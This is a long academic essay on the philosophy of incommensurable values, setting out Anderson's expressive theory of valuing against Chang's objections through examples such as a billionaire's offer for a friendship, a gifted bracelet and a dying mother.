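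In his later work, Raz largely agrees. He says that a practice is necessary for some values but not sufficient, and that we must decide by argument, using all the concepts and information we have, whether the practice sustains something good, bad or worthless. A friend's belief about money would have to pass the same test, so it would not be self-verifying in any useful sense.

Raz adds that a practice sometimes leaves a question about a value open, and two incompatible accounts of the value can both be right. He compares them to two pianists' equally good interpretations of the same Schubert sonata. Friends broadly agree that loyalty matters and that they should not sell one another. It is much less clear that their practice settles why, and in particular whether friendship is far better than money or incomparable with it. If it does not, a person could hold either view and still give a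 fair account of her own friendships, and Raz would have no reason to say that she must hold one view rather than the other to have friends.

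## Anderson on goods that call for different kinds of valuing

In *Value in Ethics and Economics*, Elizabeth Anderson reaches Raz's conclusion by starting from the attitudes that it makes sense to have towards a friend, a painting or a banknote, and asking how someone with those attitudes would act. Her argument doesn't rely on what friends believe about money. It also avoids Raz's relativity. As Chang reads her, the truth about whether friendship and money are comparable is the same for a miser as for anyone else.

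### Being good and making sense to value

For Anderson, to call something good is roughly to say that it is rational to value it. Valuing it means having a favourable attitude towards it that can stand up to reflection. In Chang's example, for a Cubist painting to be beautiful is just for it to be rational to regard it with awe and admiration. There is no further question of whether those feelings detect a beauty that was already there. But liking something is not enough to make it good, since a reader can adore a novel at fifteen and see at thirty that it did not deserve adoration.

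Anderson explains rationality through an imagined conversation. An attitude makes sense if people who followed the conversation's rules would endorse it. *Making Sense of Value* (Piper 1996), a review of Anderson's book by the philosopher Adrian Piper, sets out these rules. People who disagree about a value exchange reasons and aim for agreement. They exclude nobody who is competent to take part, give everyone equal authority to criticise, and apply their reasons consistently. They also need a way to introduce new kinds of reason, and they must admit that their actual attitudes may never quite match the rational ones.

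Goods differ in how we should value them as well as in how much. Anderson calls love, respect, admiration and use modes of valuing, and each involves its own pattern of noticing, feeling, deliberating and acting. A loving parent who sees her toddler poke a key into an electrical socket is alarmed, and the alarm gives her an urgent reason to step in. Piper points out that parents who took pride in their children's achievements but felt only regret when the children were in danger could not properly be said to value their children. More pride would not make up for what is missing, so love cannot simply be a large amount of liking.

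Each mode of valuing also has norms for how to treat its object. To use something is to make it serve one's own purposes, which is a fine way to treat a hammer but not a friend. One object can call for several modes. A violinist uses her violin but may also admire it, and because she admires it, she would not prop a door open with it. On Anderson's view, even the love people owe their mothers differs in kind, not just in strength, from the love they owe their friends.

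### Acting for someone's sake

In Anderson's expressive theory of rational action, an action is rational when it adequately expresses the attitudes that its objects merit. *Expressive Theories of Law* (2000), a later restatement she wrote with the legal scholar Richard Pildes, explains that to express an attitude in action is to act on the reasons it gives. A norm for expressing love or respect therefore specifies which goals people should accept or reject as reasons for doing which things. Expression in this sense does not require meaningful gestures.

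They adapt an example from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard. One man doesn't visit his mother in hospital because he has a contagious illness and might infect her. Another stays away because he finds hospital visits unpleasant. It is callous, and therefore wrong, to treat one's own discomfort as a reason not to visit one's mother in hospital. Neither the act nor the motive is wrong in itself, since the contagious man ought to stay away, and wanting to avoid unpleasantness is a perfectly good reason not to watch television.

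Anderson and Pildes hold that a man who is both contagious and callous still ought to stay away from his mother, because he is obliged not to endanger her. He would be doing the right thing for a reason he should not have accepted. Someone who thinks morality is only about what people do, not why, may see no fault in his conduct but could still think badly of him.

Anderson thinks that most states of affairs, or ways things might be, are worth caring about only because people, animals, communities and things are. We might naturally explain why the visit matters by its results, such as the mother's being less lonely, but on Anderson's view those results matter because she does. Anderson and Pildes say that if people were not worth caring about, there would be no reason to pay attention to their interests.

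Consequences still matter in Anderson's theory. A son who visited his mother every day without noticing that his visits exhausted her would be expressing his love badly. But Anderson rejects consequentialism, the view that people should always do whatever produces the best results. The expressive theory limits how people may pursue their goals, without making expression itself a goal. Anderson and Pildes compare it with grammar, which applies to whatever we say but does not require us to produce as many grammatical sentences as possible.

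### An ugly bracelet

The example of a gift shows where the two theories differ. Anderson imagines a woman who cherishes an ugly bracelet because a friend gave it to her. If she and the friend became enemies, it would make sense for her to stop cherishing the bracelet, even though it would be no uglier.

Suppose they are still friends and a shop will pay £60 for the bracelet. The owner never wears it and would rather have a good dinner. Her friend has moved abroad and will never find out, nor will anyone else, and the owner would not feel guilty. A theory that ranks outcomes by how far they satisfy people's preferences and give them pleasure implies that she should sell. It would imply the same for an identical bracelet she had found at the back of a drawer.

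On the expressive theory, the two bracelets call for different treatment. The one from the drawer is something to use, and she may as well sell it to pay for dinner. The other was a friend's sign of affection, and if she sells it for the price of a dinner, she treats a small pleasure as reason enough to part with it. That is a poor way to treat the friend, even though the friend loses nothing. If she needed the £60 for her child's medicine, selling it would not be a slight. Plenty of people would probably sell the gift for the dinner, but I suspect that most of them would want a better excuse than they would need to sell the one from the drawer.

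A defender of the outcome theory can reply that disloyalty is itself a bad outcome, so the owner should keep the bracelet if selling it is disloyal enough. Robert Nozick made a related proposal in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), arguing that a theory of rational choice should count an act's symbolic value along with its effects.

The theories can still conflict. Suppose three of her acquaintances are about to sell presents from their own friends, for equally trivial reasons. She can talk them out of it only in person, and she can pay for the train only by selling the bracelet. If disloyal sales are bad outcomes and all equally bad, she should make one to prevent three. Anderson's norms govern how she treats her own friend's gift, and do not require her to reduce the amount of disloyalty in the world.

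The outcome theory can be adjusted again by letting each person count her own disloyalty as worse than anyone else's. It then gives the same verdicts as Anderson's theory, and the disagreement is about which theory explains them. Anderson's seems to explain them better, because the obvious reason for the owner to give her own disloyalty special importance is that the bracelet came from her friend. But the adjustment shows that someone can accept everything Anderson says about the bracelet and still rank keeping it above selling it, so an argument against choosing the best outcome does not by itself establish incomparability.

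### Weight and status

Anderson distinguishes goods that have a weight from goods that have a status. Goods with a weight are like sugar. Two bags are worth more than one, and a person choosing between bags should take the heavier one. She thinks valuing people this way would mean trying to increase their number or how long they live, or feeling different amounts of a single attitude towards them. If people were valued this way, a man who dropped one friend to gain two equally good ones would be better off.

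Anderson holds that calling a person or a friendship intrinsically valuable generally assigns "a status, not a weight". A status determines what treatment is fitting. She says the principles that go with it are usually about how to distribute our attention and care, not how to produce the largest total. A father who ignores one daughter cannot make up for it by doting on the other, even if the total affection in the house increases, because extra affection for one does not meet what he owes the other. This is what Anderson means by giving each good its due.

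Suppose a man has promised to help a friend move house on Sunday, then learns that his mother is going into hospital that day. He will probably ask what he owes each of them, as most people would, rather than score them and go to whichever scored higher. If his mother is frightened, he may go to her first and carry boxes in the evening, or find someone else with a van. If she is only having a routine test and would rather be left alone, he may keep his promise. He can make this choice without deciding whether his mother is worth more than his friend.

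He may still have to decide whose claim on him is stronger, and that looks like a comparison. Anderson can reply that ranking two claims on one occasion is different from ranking the people who make them, just as a judge can order one creditor paid before another without thinking him a better man. I think this is right, and it explains much about how people choose.

The idea of status is less help with friendship and money, because we owe something to a friend but nothing to a yacht. It explains very well why the billionaire's offer is insulting, since the offer invites someone to treat a friend as a thing to use. But someone could accept that explanation and still think the friendship is better than the yacht. Chang grants that the distinction is interesting as a thesis about practical reason, but denies that it has the consequences for comparability that Anderson supposes. People can compare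 two things without trying to maximise anything, as when they compare several flats and take one that is good enough. To get from status to incomparability, Anderson needs the further argument that a comparison serving no practical purpose has no truth value.

### Attitudes that nobody can see

Much of the theory depends on what an attitude is, and Piper complains that the book never defines the term. Anderson calls attitudes expressive states, but these cannot include every thought, desire and impulse, because people learn to keep many of them to themselves. Piper suggests limiting attitudes to emotional responses, or dispositions to have them, that show physically, however slightly. The connection between an attitude and any particular action would then be loose enough for people to express the attitude well or badly.

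Anderson and Pildes later defined an attitude towards a person as a complex set of dispositions to perceive, feel, deliberate and act in ways directed towards that person. This answers the complaint that the term is undefined, and it is broader than Piper's proposal because it includes deliberation and action from the start. It also explains how an attitude can be hidden, since a disposition need not show itself on every occasion.

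Piper's more serious objection concerns the role of convention. In the 1993 book, Anderson says that people can value something in a particular way only in a society with norms for valuing it that way. Honour is her best example, because it is hard to see how anyone could honour anybody without shared gestures of deference or applause. Piper accepts the example but thinks honouring is unusually close to a public ritual, more like promising than admiring.

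Piper remarks that Anderson's analysis "disses dorks, geeks, nerds, and dweebs", and gives a counterexample from a television commercial. A man takes a woman to a candlelit dinner and hands her a small box that looks like a ring box. Inside is a ceramic pin with a clown's face on it. She is shocked, and the voice-over recommends sending flowers next time. Perhaps he was offering himself to her as a clown, or telling her that he loved her sense of humour. He chose a terrible way to say it, but he may still value her.

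The later paper deals with the clown pin better than the book does. Anderson and Pildes say that states of mind can be expressed well or badly, and give their own example of a lover so clumsy that he repels the person he loves, though he still loves her. They also distinguish expressing an attitude from communicating it. A shoplifter's furtive glances express her intention to steal a purse, but she does not want anyone to recognise it. So a person can have an attitude, and even express it, without communicating it, which gives Piper most of what she asked for.

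They still hold people to public standards of meaning. Someone from another culture may express disrespect by not shaking hands, even without intending any. This seems a reasonable account of what he did, though a harsh judgement of him.

### Whether the theory can rule out racism

If convention settles what an action expresses, the expressive theory might seem able only to tell people to follow the conventions they already have, which would be a poor result in a society with racist conventions. *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1995), a review of Anderson's book of the same name in the feminist philosophy journal *Hypatia*, argues that her social account of rationality cannot rule out racism as neatly as she sometimes implies.

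Anderson's rules for conversation exclude some racists, such as those who refuse to listen to the people they despise. But the conversation has to start from considerations that both sides already accept, and these may include racist ideas, for example about who is competent to take part. People could then follow the rules as they understood them and still endorse a racist attitude. Anderson can reply that the rules allow anyone to bring in new reasons, and that no existing agreement is final. But then we need a way to tell which agreement people ought to reach.

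Piper worries about the opposite mistake. She describes a man who grew up in one community, now lives and works in two others, and is an outsider in all three, though he understands each better than its own members do. Long experience of rejection has taught him to value solitude. He can explain why, but his reasons don't persuade people who have never been in his position. His values would not make sense on Anderson's test, but Piper thinks they are perfectly rational. She adds that social change often depends on people like him, who trust their own values enough to criticise everyone else's.

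Anderson does allow for criticism of this kind. She writes that if a society lacks norms for expressing attitudes its members endorse on reflection, the rational thing to do is invent such norms. Piper replies that people must then be able to have these attitudes before the norms exist, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that valuing depends on shared norms.

The expressive theory of action is stronger than the conversational test. It requires people to express the right attitudes, and Anderson and Pildes say that equality requires people to reject subordinating a racial group as a reason for classifying by race. Convention may determine whether a handshake or a bow shows respect, but not who deserves it. The theory therefore rules out racism, but only because it starts from the claim that everyone deserves respect, which the idea of expression does not prove.

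The *Hypatia* review also finds the failure useful, since it lets Anderson's theory account for the complexity of racism. The later paper has a fitting example, in which a critic reads a novel in a way that makes its author look simple-minded because she cannot imagine him being sophisticated. Her review expresses contempt for him, though she does not know she has it.

### Kinds of valuation in law

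The legal scholar Cass Sunstein brought Anderson's idea into law in *Incommensurability and Valuation in Law* (1994). He distinguishes the level at which people value something from the kind of valuation they give it, and argues that many legal disputes are about kinds. In 1978, for instance, the US Supreme Court stopped work on a nearly finished dam in Tennessee because it threatened the snail darter, a three-inch fish that the Endangered Species Act protected. Someone who valued the fish only for its use would have asked what it was worth to anyone, and the answer was probably very little. The Act treated the survival of a species as something other than one more benefit to set against the cost of a dam. (Congress exempted the dam the following year.)

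Chang lists Sunstein among those who endorse Anderson's account with variations, but he defines incommensurability differently. For Sunstein, goods are incommensurable when we cannot put them on a single scale without distorting our considered judgements about what they are like. This definition describes goods with no common unit, so a judge could accept Sunstein's point about kinds of valuation and still hold that saving a species was better than finishing a dam.

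Anderson and Pildes apply the expressive theory to the state itself. They argue that a law denying Black citizens the vote expresses contempt for them, even if every legislator who supported it felt no contempt and only wanted to please white voters. The legal scholar Matthew Adler had criticised expressive theories of law, but his criticism addressed the linguistic meaning of legal decisions. Anderson and Pildes replied that expression is broader than linguistic meaning. In his response, Adler agreed that the two sides had not addressed the same question.

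Other lawyers disagree about how closely expression and incommensurability are connected, and Gardbaum discusses two opposing articles in *Law, incommensurability, and expression*. Gillian Hadfield uses Anderson's theory to argue that people make some contracts for expressive reasons and not as a calculated risk. A wife's guarantee of her husband's business debts may be one such contract. If she did not think of herself as taking a gamble, Hadfield argues, her choice to sign does not justify enforcing the guarantee in the usual way. Alan Strudler replies that incommensurability has no necessary link with expression and that in practice the two seldom go together. He seems right that the link is not necessary, because the wife's signature can express loyalty to her husband even though the debt is an exact sum of money.

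## Anderson on comparisons that serve no purpose

In her essay *Practical Reason and Incommensurable Goods* (1997), Anderson argues that if nobody has a good reason to ask which of two goods is better, the question has no true answer. She thinks questions about value differ in this way from a question like how many blades of grass there are in Hyde Park, which has a definite answer even though nobody has a reason to count them.

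Her argument extends the idea that to be good is to be something it is rational to value. If that is right, being better must also be a matter of which attitudes are rational. As Chang explains the view in her thesis, one thing is better than another when there is some attitude that it makes sense to have to a greater degree towards the first. If it makes sense to admire one pianist more than another, she is the better pianist, and there is nothing more to her being better than that. Anderson calls this approach pragmatism, and she draws a further conclusion from it:

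1. A value judgement that does not help to guide what anyone does or feels has no truth value, which means that it is neither true nor false.
2. If there is no good reason to compare the overall values of two goods, a judgement about which is better does not guide anything.
3. That judgement therefore has no truth value, and the goods are incomparable.

Anderson calls the result the "no good reasons principle". Chang classes it as a form of constitutive incommensurability because, on Anderson's view, the love or respect that a good merits helps make it the good it is and also leaves us with no good reason to compare it with money.

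Anderson's principle should not cover every case in which people have good reason not to compare two things. If a tyrant will imprison anyone who ranks two pianists, people have an excellent reason not to compare them, but one may still be the better player. Anderson can reply that the comparison would still have a use, since it would help a concert hall decide whom to book. A comparison has a purpose if its answer could guide someone, even if looking for that answer is dangerous or unpleasant.

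Anderson thinks a comparison may serve no purpose because it is pointless or dull, because the choice is better left to whim, or because the goods play such different roles in deliberation that comparing them is incoherent.

### Ranking all the art in the world

Anderson imagines a Michelin guide to the ten billion greatest artworks of all time. She says only "philistines, snobs, and prigs" would want to compile one. We have reason not to be such people, so no project we would endorse on reflection needs the ranking. By her principle, a great many artworks are therefore incomparable.

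Chang replies that decent people need such comparisons. The judge of a contest for young New York artists may have to choose between a piece of doggerel and some subway graffiti. A charity's funding committee may have to choose between a Bach concerto at Carnegie Hall and a temporary showing of a Picasso nude at the Museum of Modern Art. In her thesis, Chang adds a teacher who must decide which child's picture earns a gold star. The teacher will also consider how hard each child tried and who needs encouragement, but the merit of the pictures matters too. Chang thinks Anderson overlooks these uses because Anderson assumes that a comparison is useful only if it settles a choice by itself.

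Comparing two things can serve a purpose even when ranking everything would not. Anyone might need to know how far one particular house in France is from another, though nobody needs a table of the distances between every two houses there.

Chang goes further and says that every comparison she can think of, however silly in the abstract, could matter to some possible choice. If she is right, the principle never makes anything incomparable. Anderson could restrict it to choices that people actually face, but then the doggerel and the graffiti would become comparable when someone announced the contest, and might stop being comparable once the judge had awarded the prize. A determined pragmatist could accept this, but it is strange because the works themselves have not changed.

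Anderson's better reply is that her principle concerns overall value. The funding committee is comparing two proposals, and it might choose the one that would attract more schoolchildren. Some committees probably do choose without judging whether the Bach is better than the Picasso. But the judge of an art contest can hardly ignore artistic merit, so at least some of the pairs that Anderson finds too silly to compare are comparable in artistic merit.

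Dullness has little to do with comparing friendship and money, because someone who has just received the billionaire's offer may find the comparison offensive but is unlikely to find it boring.

### A free Sunday

Some choices seem to go better without much thought. Anderson's example is deciding what to do on a leisurely Sunday afternoon, when it makes sense to leave room for whims and moods. Scoring a walk, a film and a nap before choosing one would defeat the purpose of a free afternoon.

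Chang accepts that reason may allow us to choose on a whim, but argues that we can still have good reason to compare. A diner may pick chocolate cake over passion fruit mousse because she is in the mood for it, and still have good reason to ask which is more nutritious. To exclude that reason, Anderson would have to say that the diner must follow her mood. But that would take away her freedom to follow it or not, which is what made the idea attractive.

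Comparing the walk with the film would spoil the afternoon, but that does not show that the answer would be useless. The spoiled afternoon, like the tyrant's prison, is a bad consequence of making the comparison. A visitor with only one afternoon in the city might be glad to know which was better.

Chang concedes more in her thesis. She defends comparativism, the view that whether a choice is justified depends on how the options compare, but she admits that whims are an exception. A diner can justifiably choose lemon tart because she feels like it, even if the pumpkin flan would give her more pleasure. This concession does not help Anderson much, because the whim justifies choosing the tart even though the flan is better in one respect. A justified choice made on a whim is therefore no evidence that the options are incomparable.

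Chang also argues that whims justify only trivial choices. If one of the desserts might be poisoned, feeling like lemon tart would be a poor reason to eat it, and people cannot usually justify choosing a career or a spouse on a whim. So even if Anderson were right about Sundays, she would have found incomparability only in trivial choices, where it matters least. Giving up a close friend is not trivial, and someone who took the billionaire's money on a whim would probably seem worse than someone who had thought it over first.

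### A dying mother and a friend

In Anderson's remaining example, which is much more serious, a woman can save her dying mother only by giving up a friendship. (Perhaps the only suitable kidney donor loathes the friend and will donate only if the woman never sees the friend again.) Anderson says that the woman can decide by considering what she owes to each of them, without asking whether her mother's life is more valuable than the friendship. Love for a mother and love for a friend differ in kind, so there is no single attitude that one person merits more of than the other. Anderson concludes that comparing the two goods directly would be incoherent.

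Chang agrees in her thesis that the woman should save her mother, but her reason is that the mother's life is more valuable. In her 2001 article, Chang finds two arguments in Anderson's treatment of the case. The first is that goods are comparable only if they share a common unit, and these do not. This argument does not need pragmatism, because goods that cannot sensibly be compared are incomparable whether or not anyone has a use for the comparison. The second is that a comparison could guide the woman only if she ought to maximise something. Since it is wrong to treat mothers and friends as quantities to maximise, the comparison has no use, and the pragmatist principle implies that the goods are incomparable.

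Chang answers that we can compare things without a unit of measurement and without trying to maximise anything. A Monet can be better than a child's finger painting because its beauty is of a finer quality, not because it has more of the same beauty. In her introduction to the 1997 collection, she adds that more of a quality is not always better, even by that quality's own standard, since a person can be too friendly. A person can also ask which of two actions better fulfils a duty without trying to bring about the best consequences.

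These replies defeat both arguments as Chang states them. But they show only that the woman could compare her mother's life with the friendship, not that she has any reason to. Anderson can still say that what the woman owes her mother and her friend settles the choice, so she would not need an overall ranking. On a pragmatist view, that would be enough to make the goods incommensurable. Anderson's reply works only if the woman can decide what she owes without ranking the two goods.

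### Whether an obligation hides a comparison

Chang argues that duties do depend on comparisons. Suppose a man lives near his parents rather than in an exciting city far away because he has a duty to them. The duty justifies his choice if those are his only options. But if he could also build an extension and have them move in, the same duty may no longer justify merely living nearby, because it supports an option only if that option fulfils it at least as well as the others do. Chang distinguishes the duty from the comparison it depends on. She likens the duty to a premise in an argument, which supports the conclusion only because of a rule of logic that is not itself a premise.

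This test does reveal a comparison in the mother's case. Giving up the friend fulfils the woman's duty to her mother better than keeping the friend would. Anderson can accept this comparison because it concerns how well two actions fulfil one duty, not the overall value of a life or a friendship.

The woman also has a duty to her friend, which favours keeping the friendship. But that duty may lapse in this case. A promise to meet for lunch is not a promise to come whatever happens, and friendship may never have included a right to someone's company at the cost of her mother's life. If so, only the duty to her mother remains, and there is nothing to rank it against.

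We can test whether this account is complete by changing what is at stake. Suppose the operation would give the mother only one more week, or that she is well and the man is offering to mend her roof. If the benefit to the mother is small enough, the woman ought to keep her friend. Anderson can say in each case which claim lapses, but the answer will depend on how much the mother would gain and how close the friendship is. It is hard to see how the woman could find the answer without judging how much is at stake on each side.

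She might still be ranking only two claims, like the man who had promised to help a friend move house. The doctoral dissertation *Value, Commensurability, and Practical Reason* (2004) connects choice and value more closely, arguing that the comparative value of two goods depends on the reasons for choosing between them. The connection is probably not so simple. A father should save his own drowning child before a stranger's because of his relationship with the child, not because the child is worth more. Anderson can say the same about the woman and her mother, though this is slightly awkward for a pragmatist. She reduces value to what we have reason to do and feel, so she must explain why the reasons that settle such an important choice do not show which good is better.

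Chang tests whether two very different things can be compared overall by setting an outstanding example of one kind against a trivial example of the other. Suppose a person can either spare himself a small inconvenience or save a stranger from severe physical and emotional trauma. We can say that sparing himself is more prudent and saving the stranger is morally better, but also that saving the stranger is better overall. We must then be comparing the two acts in some respect, even if it has no name.

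We can do the same with the mother's life and a slight friendship, such as one between two people who swap family photographs at a bus stop. The life plainly matters more. Someone with no ties to any of these people could see this, and would rely on it if he had to choose between driving the mother to hospital and patching up a quarrel at the bus stop. Anderson might say that he owes more to a person in danger of death, but a natural explanation of why he does is that a life matters so much more. The example does not show how the mother's life compares with a very close friendship, but it makes it hard to believe that lives and friendships are too different in kind to compare at all.

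### Neither true nor false

Even if Anderson's argument succeeds, its conclusion differs slightly from Raz's. *Incommensurable Values* calls goods incommensurable when it is false that either is better and false that they are equally good. On Anderson's view, these claims are neither true nor false, so the entry suggests that "constitutive indeterminacy" would more accurately describe what she defends.

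This is partly a matter of labels. Chang's definition of incomparability covers both possibilities because it requires only that no positive relation truly holds. *Incommensurability and healthcare priority setting* also uses a broad definition that covers a wide range of problems with comparing. But the difference affects what the woman could honestly tell her friend.

Suppose the friend asks whether the mother's life was worth more than their friendship. If the two goods are strictly incomparable, the woman can truthfully say no. On Anderson's view, neither "yes" nor "no" is true, and the woman should decline the question and explain what she owed to her mother. Many people would find this answer more decent. But Anderson's view creates a problem for the doctrine, because Raz thinks friends must believe that neither friendship nor money is better than the other, and on her view that belief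 is not true.

Anderson's indeterminacy also differs from ordinary vagueness. It may be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald, because the word has no sharp boundary. *Incommensurable Values* reports that some philosophers explain hard comparisons the same way, holding that one good is better or the two are equal, but it is indeterminate which. Making "better" more precise could settle such a case but not Anderson's, because she objects that the comparison has no use, however precisely we state it.

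The distinction between incomparability and vagueness matters most if the woman's choice depends on how the two goods compare. If they are strictly incomparable, Sen's rule would let her choose either, even if that meant letting her mother die. If "better" is merely vague, it may be indeterminate which choice she can justify. Both results are hard to accept, since she clearly ought to save her mother. Anderson avoids them by basing the choice on obligation, so it does not matter to the woman that the comparison has no truth value.

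The same approach works for the billionaire's offer, but less well for Chang's example of a person who has neither friends nor luxuries and must decide which to pursue. Since she has no friends yet, obligations to friends cannot settle her choice. She has a good reason to ask whether friendship would be better than the luxuries, so by Anderson's own principle the comparison has a use.

Anderson could reply that someone choosing between very different goods should ask what kind of person she wants to be. Chang suggests that when Anderson and other philosophers appeal to such ideals, they may be describing the respects, often unnamed, in which we compare those goods.

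## How friendship could be better than money and still not for sale

Near the end of her 1997 essay, Anderson says that people sometimes deny that one good is more valuable than another because they think the first has "an incomparably higher value altogether". She calls this hierarchical incommensurability. Chang agrees that friendship is a higher good than money, but she takes this to mean that friendship is better, however much money is added.

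If friendship is better than money, someone who turns down a billionaire's offer of a million dollars for a friendship may do so for the ordinary reason that the friendship is worth more. Two other explanations also don't require friendship and money to be incomparable. Perhaps friends should not act on such an offer, whatever the money is worth. Or perhaps people have better friendships if they don't think of them in terms of prices. Any of these would explain why someone refuses the money, but it is harder to explain why she resents being asked.

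In her thesis, Chang argues that "higher" already implies a comparison, because a good can only be higher in some respect. Sexual pleasure may be a higher pleasure than eating, and virtuosity on the violin is a higher accomplishment than tying one's shoelaces. When people call friendship higher than money, she thinks they probably mean higher with respect to well-being, and it is then natural to say that friendship is better in that respect. Anderson could reply that friendship has a higher status, not a greater weight, but ranking friendship above money in status still compares the two.

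### The butcher and the million dollars

On the usual account of higher goods, called lexical superiority, even the smallest amount of a higher good is better than any amount of a lower one. Dictionaries order words in a similar way, putting "azure" before "baa" because "a" comes before "b", whatever letters follow.

If friendship were lexically superior to money, that would explain why nobody should accept the million, or ten million, but it would also make very slight friendships better than any amount of money. Chang describes a friendship she might have with the local butcher, in which they ask about each other's children and chat a little awkwardly about the weather and politics when she comes in for her side of beef. It is better to have this friendship than not, but she thinks it is clearly not better than a million dollars' worth of market goods.

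Other higher goods raise the same problem. Three seconds of life do not seem better than a lifetime of delicious food, and the freedom to drink cranberry juice in public does not seem better than a billion dollars' worth of luxuries. Chang makes a similar point about happiness in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*. Birthday greetings from a distant acquaintance would add less to someone's well-being than the best meal of her life.

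A defender of lexical superiority might deny that the butcher is a friend, but she would then be saying that a relationship outranks money only if it is close enough, which is very nearly Chang's own view.

The legal scholar Laurence Tribe suggested a more promising case: no number of desserts seems worth losing even slight use of one's limbs. Chang reports that the philosopher James Griffin traced such judgements to the limits of human experience. People soon tire of desserts, but an immortal who enjoyed every one as much as the first might give up a little toe for an endless supply.

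The butcher example shows only that his friendship is not better than the million, which doesn't make it worse. In *Problems of Incommensurability*, Boot allows that two options may not be fully comparable when one offers a little of a more important value and the other a lot of a less important one, unless the more important value has lexical priority. A defender of incomparability could therefore accept Chang's example and say that the butcher's friendship and the million are incomparable. This is hard to believe, since many people would probably give up his friendship for much less than a million, such as a new kitchen. It is more plausible for a middling friendship, such as one with a former colleague you see twice a year.

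### Better than any sum of money

Chang's alternative starts from particular goods, not whole types. A good A is emphatically better than a good B if A is better than B and also better than every item of B's type that is at least as good as B. Suppose that her friendship with Eve is better than a million dollars. If it remains better however many dollars the billionaire adds, it is emphatically better than the million. (Strictly, Chang compares two packages: the friendship together with the money she already has, and a million dollars more without the friendship.)

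On this account, one type of good is higher than another if at least one item of the first type is emphatically better than at least one item of the second. The friendship with Eve is enough to make friendship a higher type of good than money. Money is not also higher than friendship, even though a million dollars may well be better than the butcher's friendship. To be emphatically better, the million would also have to be better than every friendship at least as good as the butcher's, and it is not better than the friendship with Eve.

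*Incommensurable Values* describes Griffin's similar idea of discontinuity, on which enough of one value outranks any amount of another. Griffin's test requires a friendship to be better than every sum of money, whereas Chang's requires it to be better than the sum on offer and anything at least as good as that sum. The two tests give the same result for money, because a friendship better than a million dollars is also better than any smaller sum. They could give different results for paintings, if some paintings are incomparable with the one on offer.

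In her thesis, Chang set the threshold by quality, in this case closeness. On this view, listening to a friend's troubles for one minute is better than any amount of money, while meeting her for coffee typically is not. This seems to go too far, because someone who missed that minute because she was collecting twenty million dollars, and called her friend back the same evening, would hardly have made a mistake. The 2001 definition avoids the problem because it can apply to the friendship as a whole.

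An invented example shows how a good can be better than any sum of money without being infinitely valuable. Suppose m dollars of market goods are worth 100m/(m + 100,000) points, and a close friendship is worth 150 points. The first $100,000 is worth 50 points, but each further dollar adds less than the one before, and the total never reaches 100, so no sum is worth as much as the friendship. If the butcher's friendship is worth 2 points, about $2,040 would match it. Chang's definition does not need a common unit like these points, but the example shows that a friendship could share a unit with money and still have no price in dollars.

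Now suppose someone can earn $10,000 from a month's work abroad, with a 1 in 1,000 chance that her absence will end a close friendship. The usual way to allow for a risk is to multiply the possible loss by its probability. The expected loss is then 0.15 points and the money is worth about 9.1 points, so she should go.

Lexical superiority gives a different result. On the usual way of extending it to risks, she should choose whatever gives her the best chance of keeping the friendship and consider the money only to break ties. She should then stay at home even if the chance of losing the friendship were one in a trillion. Hardly anyone lives like this. Chang points out that it can be reasonable to cross a busy road for a dessert, despite some risk of injury or death.

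But the invented figures also permit much larger risks:

| Money on offer | Value in points | Largest risk to the friendship worth taking |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 9.1 | 6% |
| $100,000 | 50 | 33% |
| $1 million | 90.9 | 61% |
| $1 billion | 99.99 | 67% |

Suppose the billionaire offers a million dollars for a coin toss that ends the friendship if it lands heads. The expected loss is 75 points and the money is worth 90.9, so she should accept. Most friends would refuse, and would probably be as offended as by the original offer.

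Giving the friendship a higher value solves only part of the problem. At 15,000 points, the coin toss carries an expected loss of 7,500 points, so she should refuse it. But the job abroad now carries an expected loss of 15 points, which is more than $10,000 is worth to her, so she should refuse that too. She should still accept a risk of 1 in 10,000 for that sum, whether it comes from a slightly safer job or from the billionaire paying her to draw one of ten thousand tickets, one of which would end the friendship. The money and the risk are the same in both cases, but only the draw is insulting. To explain the difference, she would have to rank avoiding the exchange itself alongside the friendship and the money, as in the three-place ranking that Raz discusses.

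Ranking friendship above money explains some of the indignation. The billionaire's offer suggests that the person receiving it might put a yacht before Eve, and people resent being thought contemptible. But if a collector keeps raising his offer for a painting that its owner wouldn't sell at any price, she will probably find him tiresome rather than insulting.

### Reasons that a friend sets aside

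An offer of money might instead be a reason that friends should not act on. Raz introduced the general idea of an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons, in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975). In one of his examples, a friend tells Ann about an investment late in the evening, and she has to decide by midnight. She turns it down because she is too tired to trust her judgement. Her tiredness is a reason not to act on the merits of the investment, whatever they are. She does not think the investment is bad, or that her tiredness outweighs the profit.

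Friendship could exclude the billionaire's money in the same way. Raising the offer would make no difference, because it would only strengthen a reason she should not act on. The exclusion could also cover the coin toss and the draw but not the wages from a job abroad, so it fits the contrast between direct and indirect exchange better than a ranking of friendship and money does.

Raz does not use exclusionary reasons to explain why friendship and money are incomparable. Chang treats incomparability and exclusionary reasons separately, though she has some sympathy with the legal scholar Richard Warner, who connects them. In *Does incommensurability matter?*, Warner imagines a policy that would help the economy but put a little lead in the drinking water, mentally disabling one in every thousand infants in a small residential area. He thinks a society should ask whether being willing to disable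 infants for economic gain is part of who it wants to be. He denies that this concern is just one more reason to weigh. If it were, a large enough gain might outweigh it. Someone who receives the billionaire's offer might similarly ask what sort of friend she wants to be, and not how much the money would add to her life.

In *Comparison Excluding Commitments*, Cho and Warner (2016) argue that a commitment can block comparison on a common scale even if the scale exists. They distinguish this from the lack of a suitable measure, which they think courts can usually remedy by constructing one. But if friendship and money have places on such a scale, they are comparable, and the commitment only stops a friend from relying on the comparison. An exclusionary reason can therefore explain her refusal to sell the friendship without making the two goods incomparable.

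It is hard to say which reasons friendship excludes. Chang would take the million to pay for her mother's operation, so the exclusion cannot cover everything that money buys. If it covers a yacht but not an operation, the obvious explanation is that the operation matters more, which brings back the comparison. Warner himself stresses that a town council that funds the police at the schools' expense must be able to explain why its reasons were better. A private person usually owes fewer explanations, but if the million would have paid her daughter's university fees, the daughter might ask why she turned it down, and "I don't act on that kind of reason" would be a poor answer.

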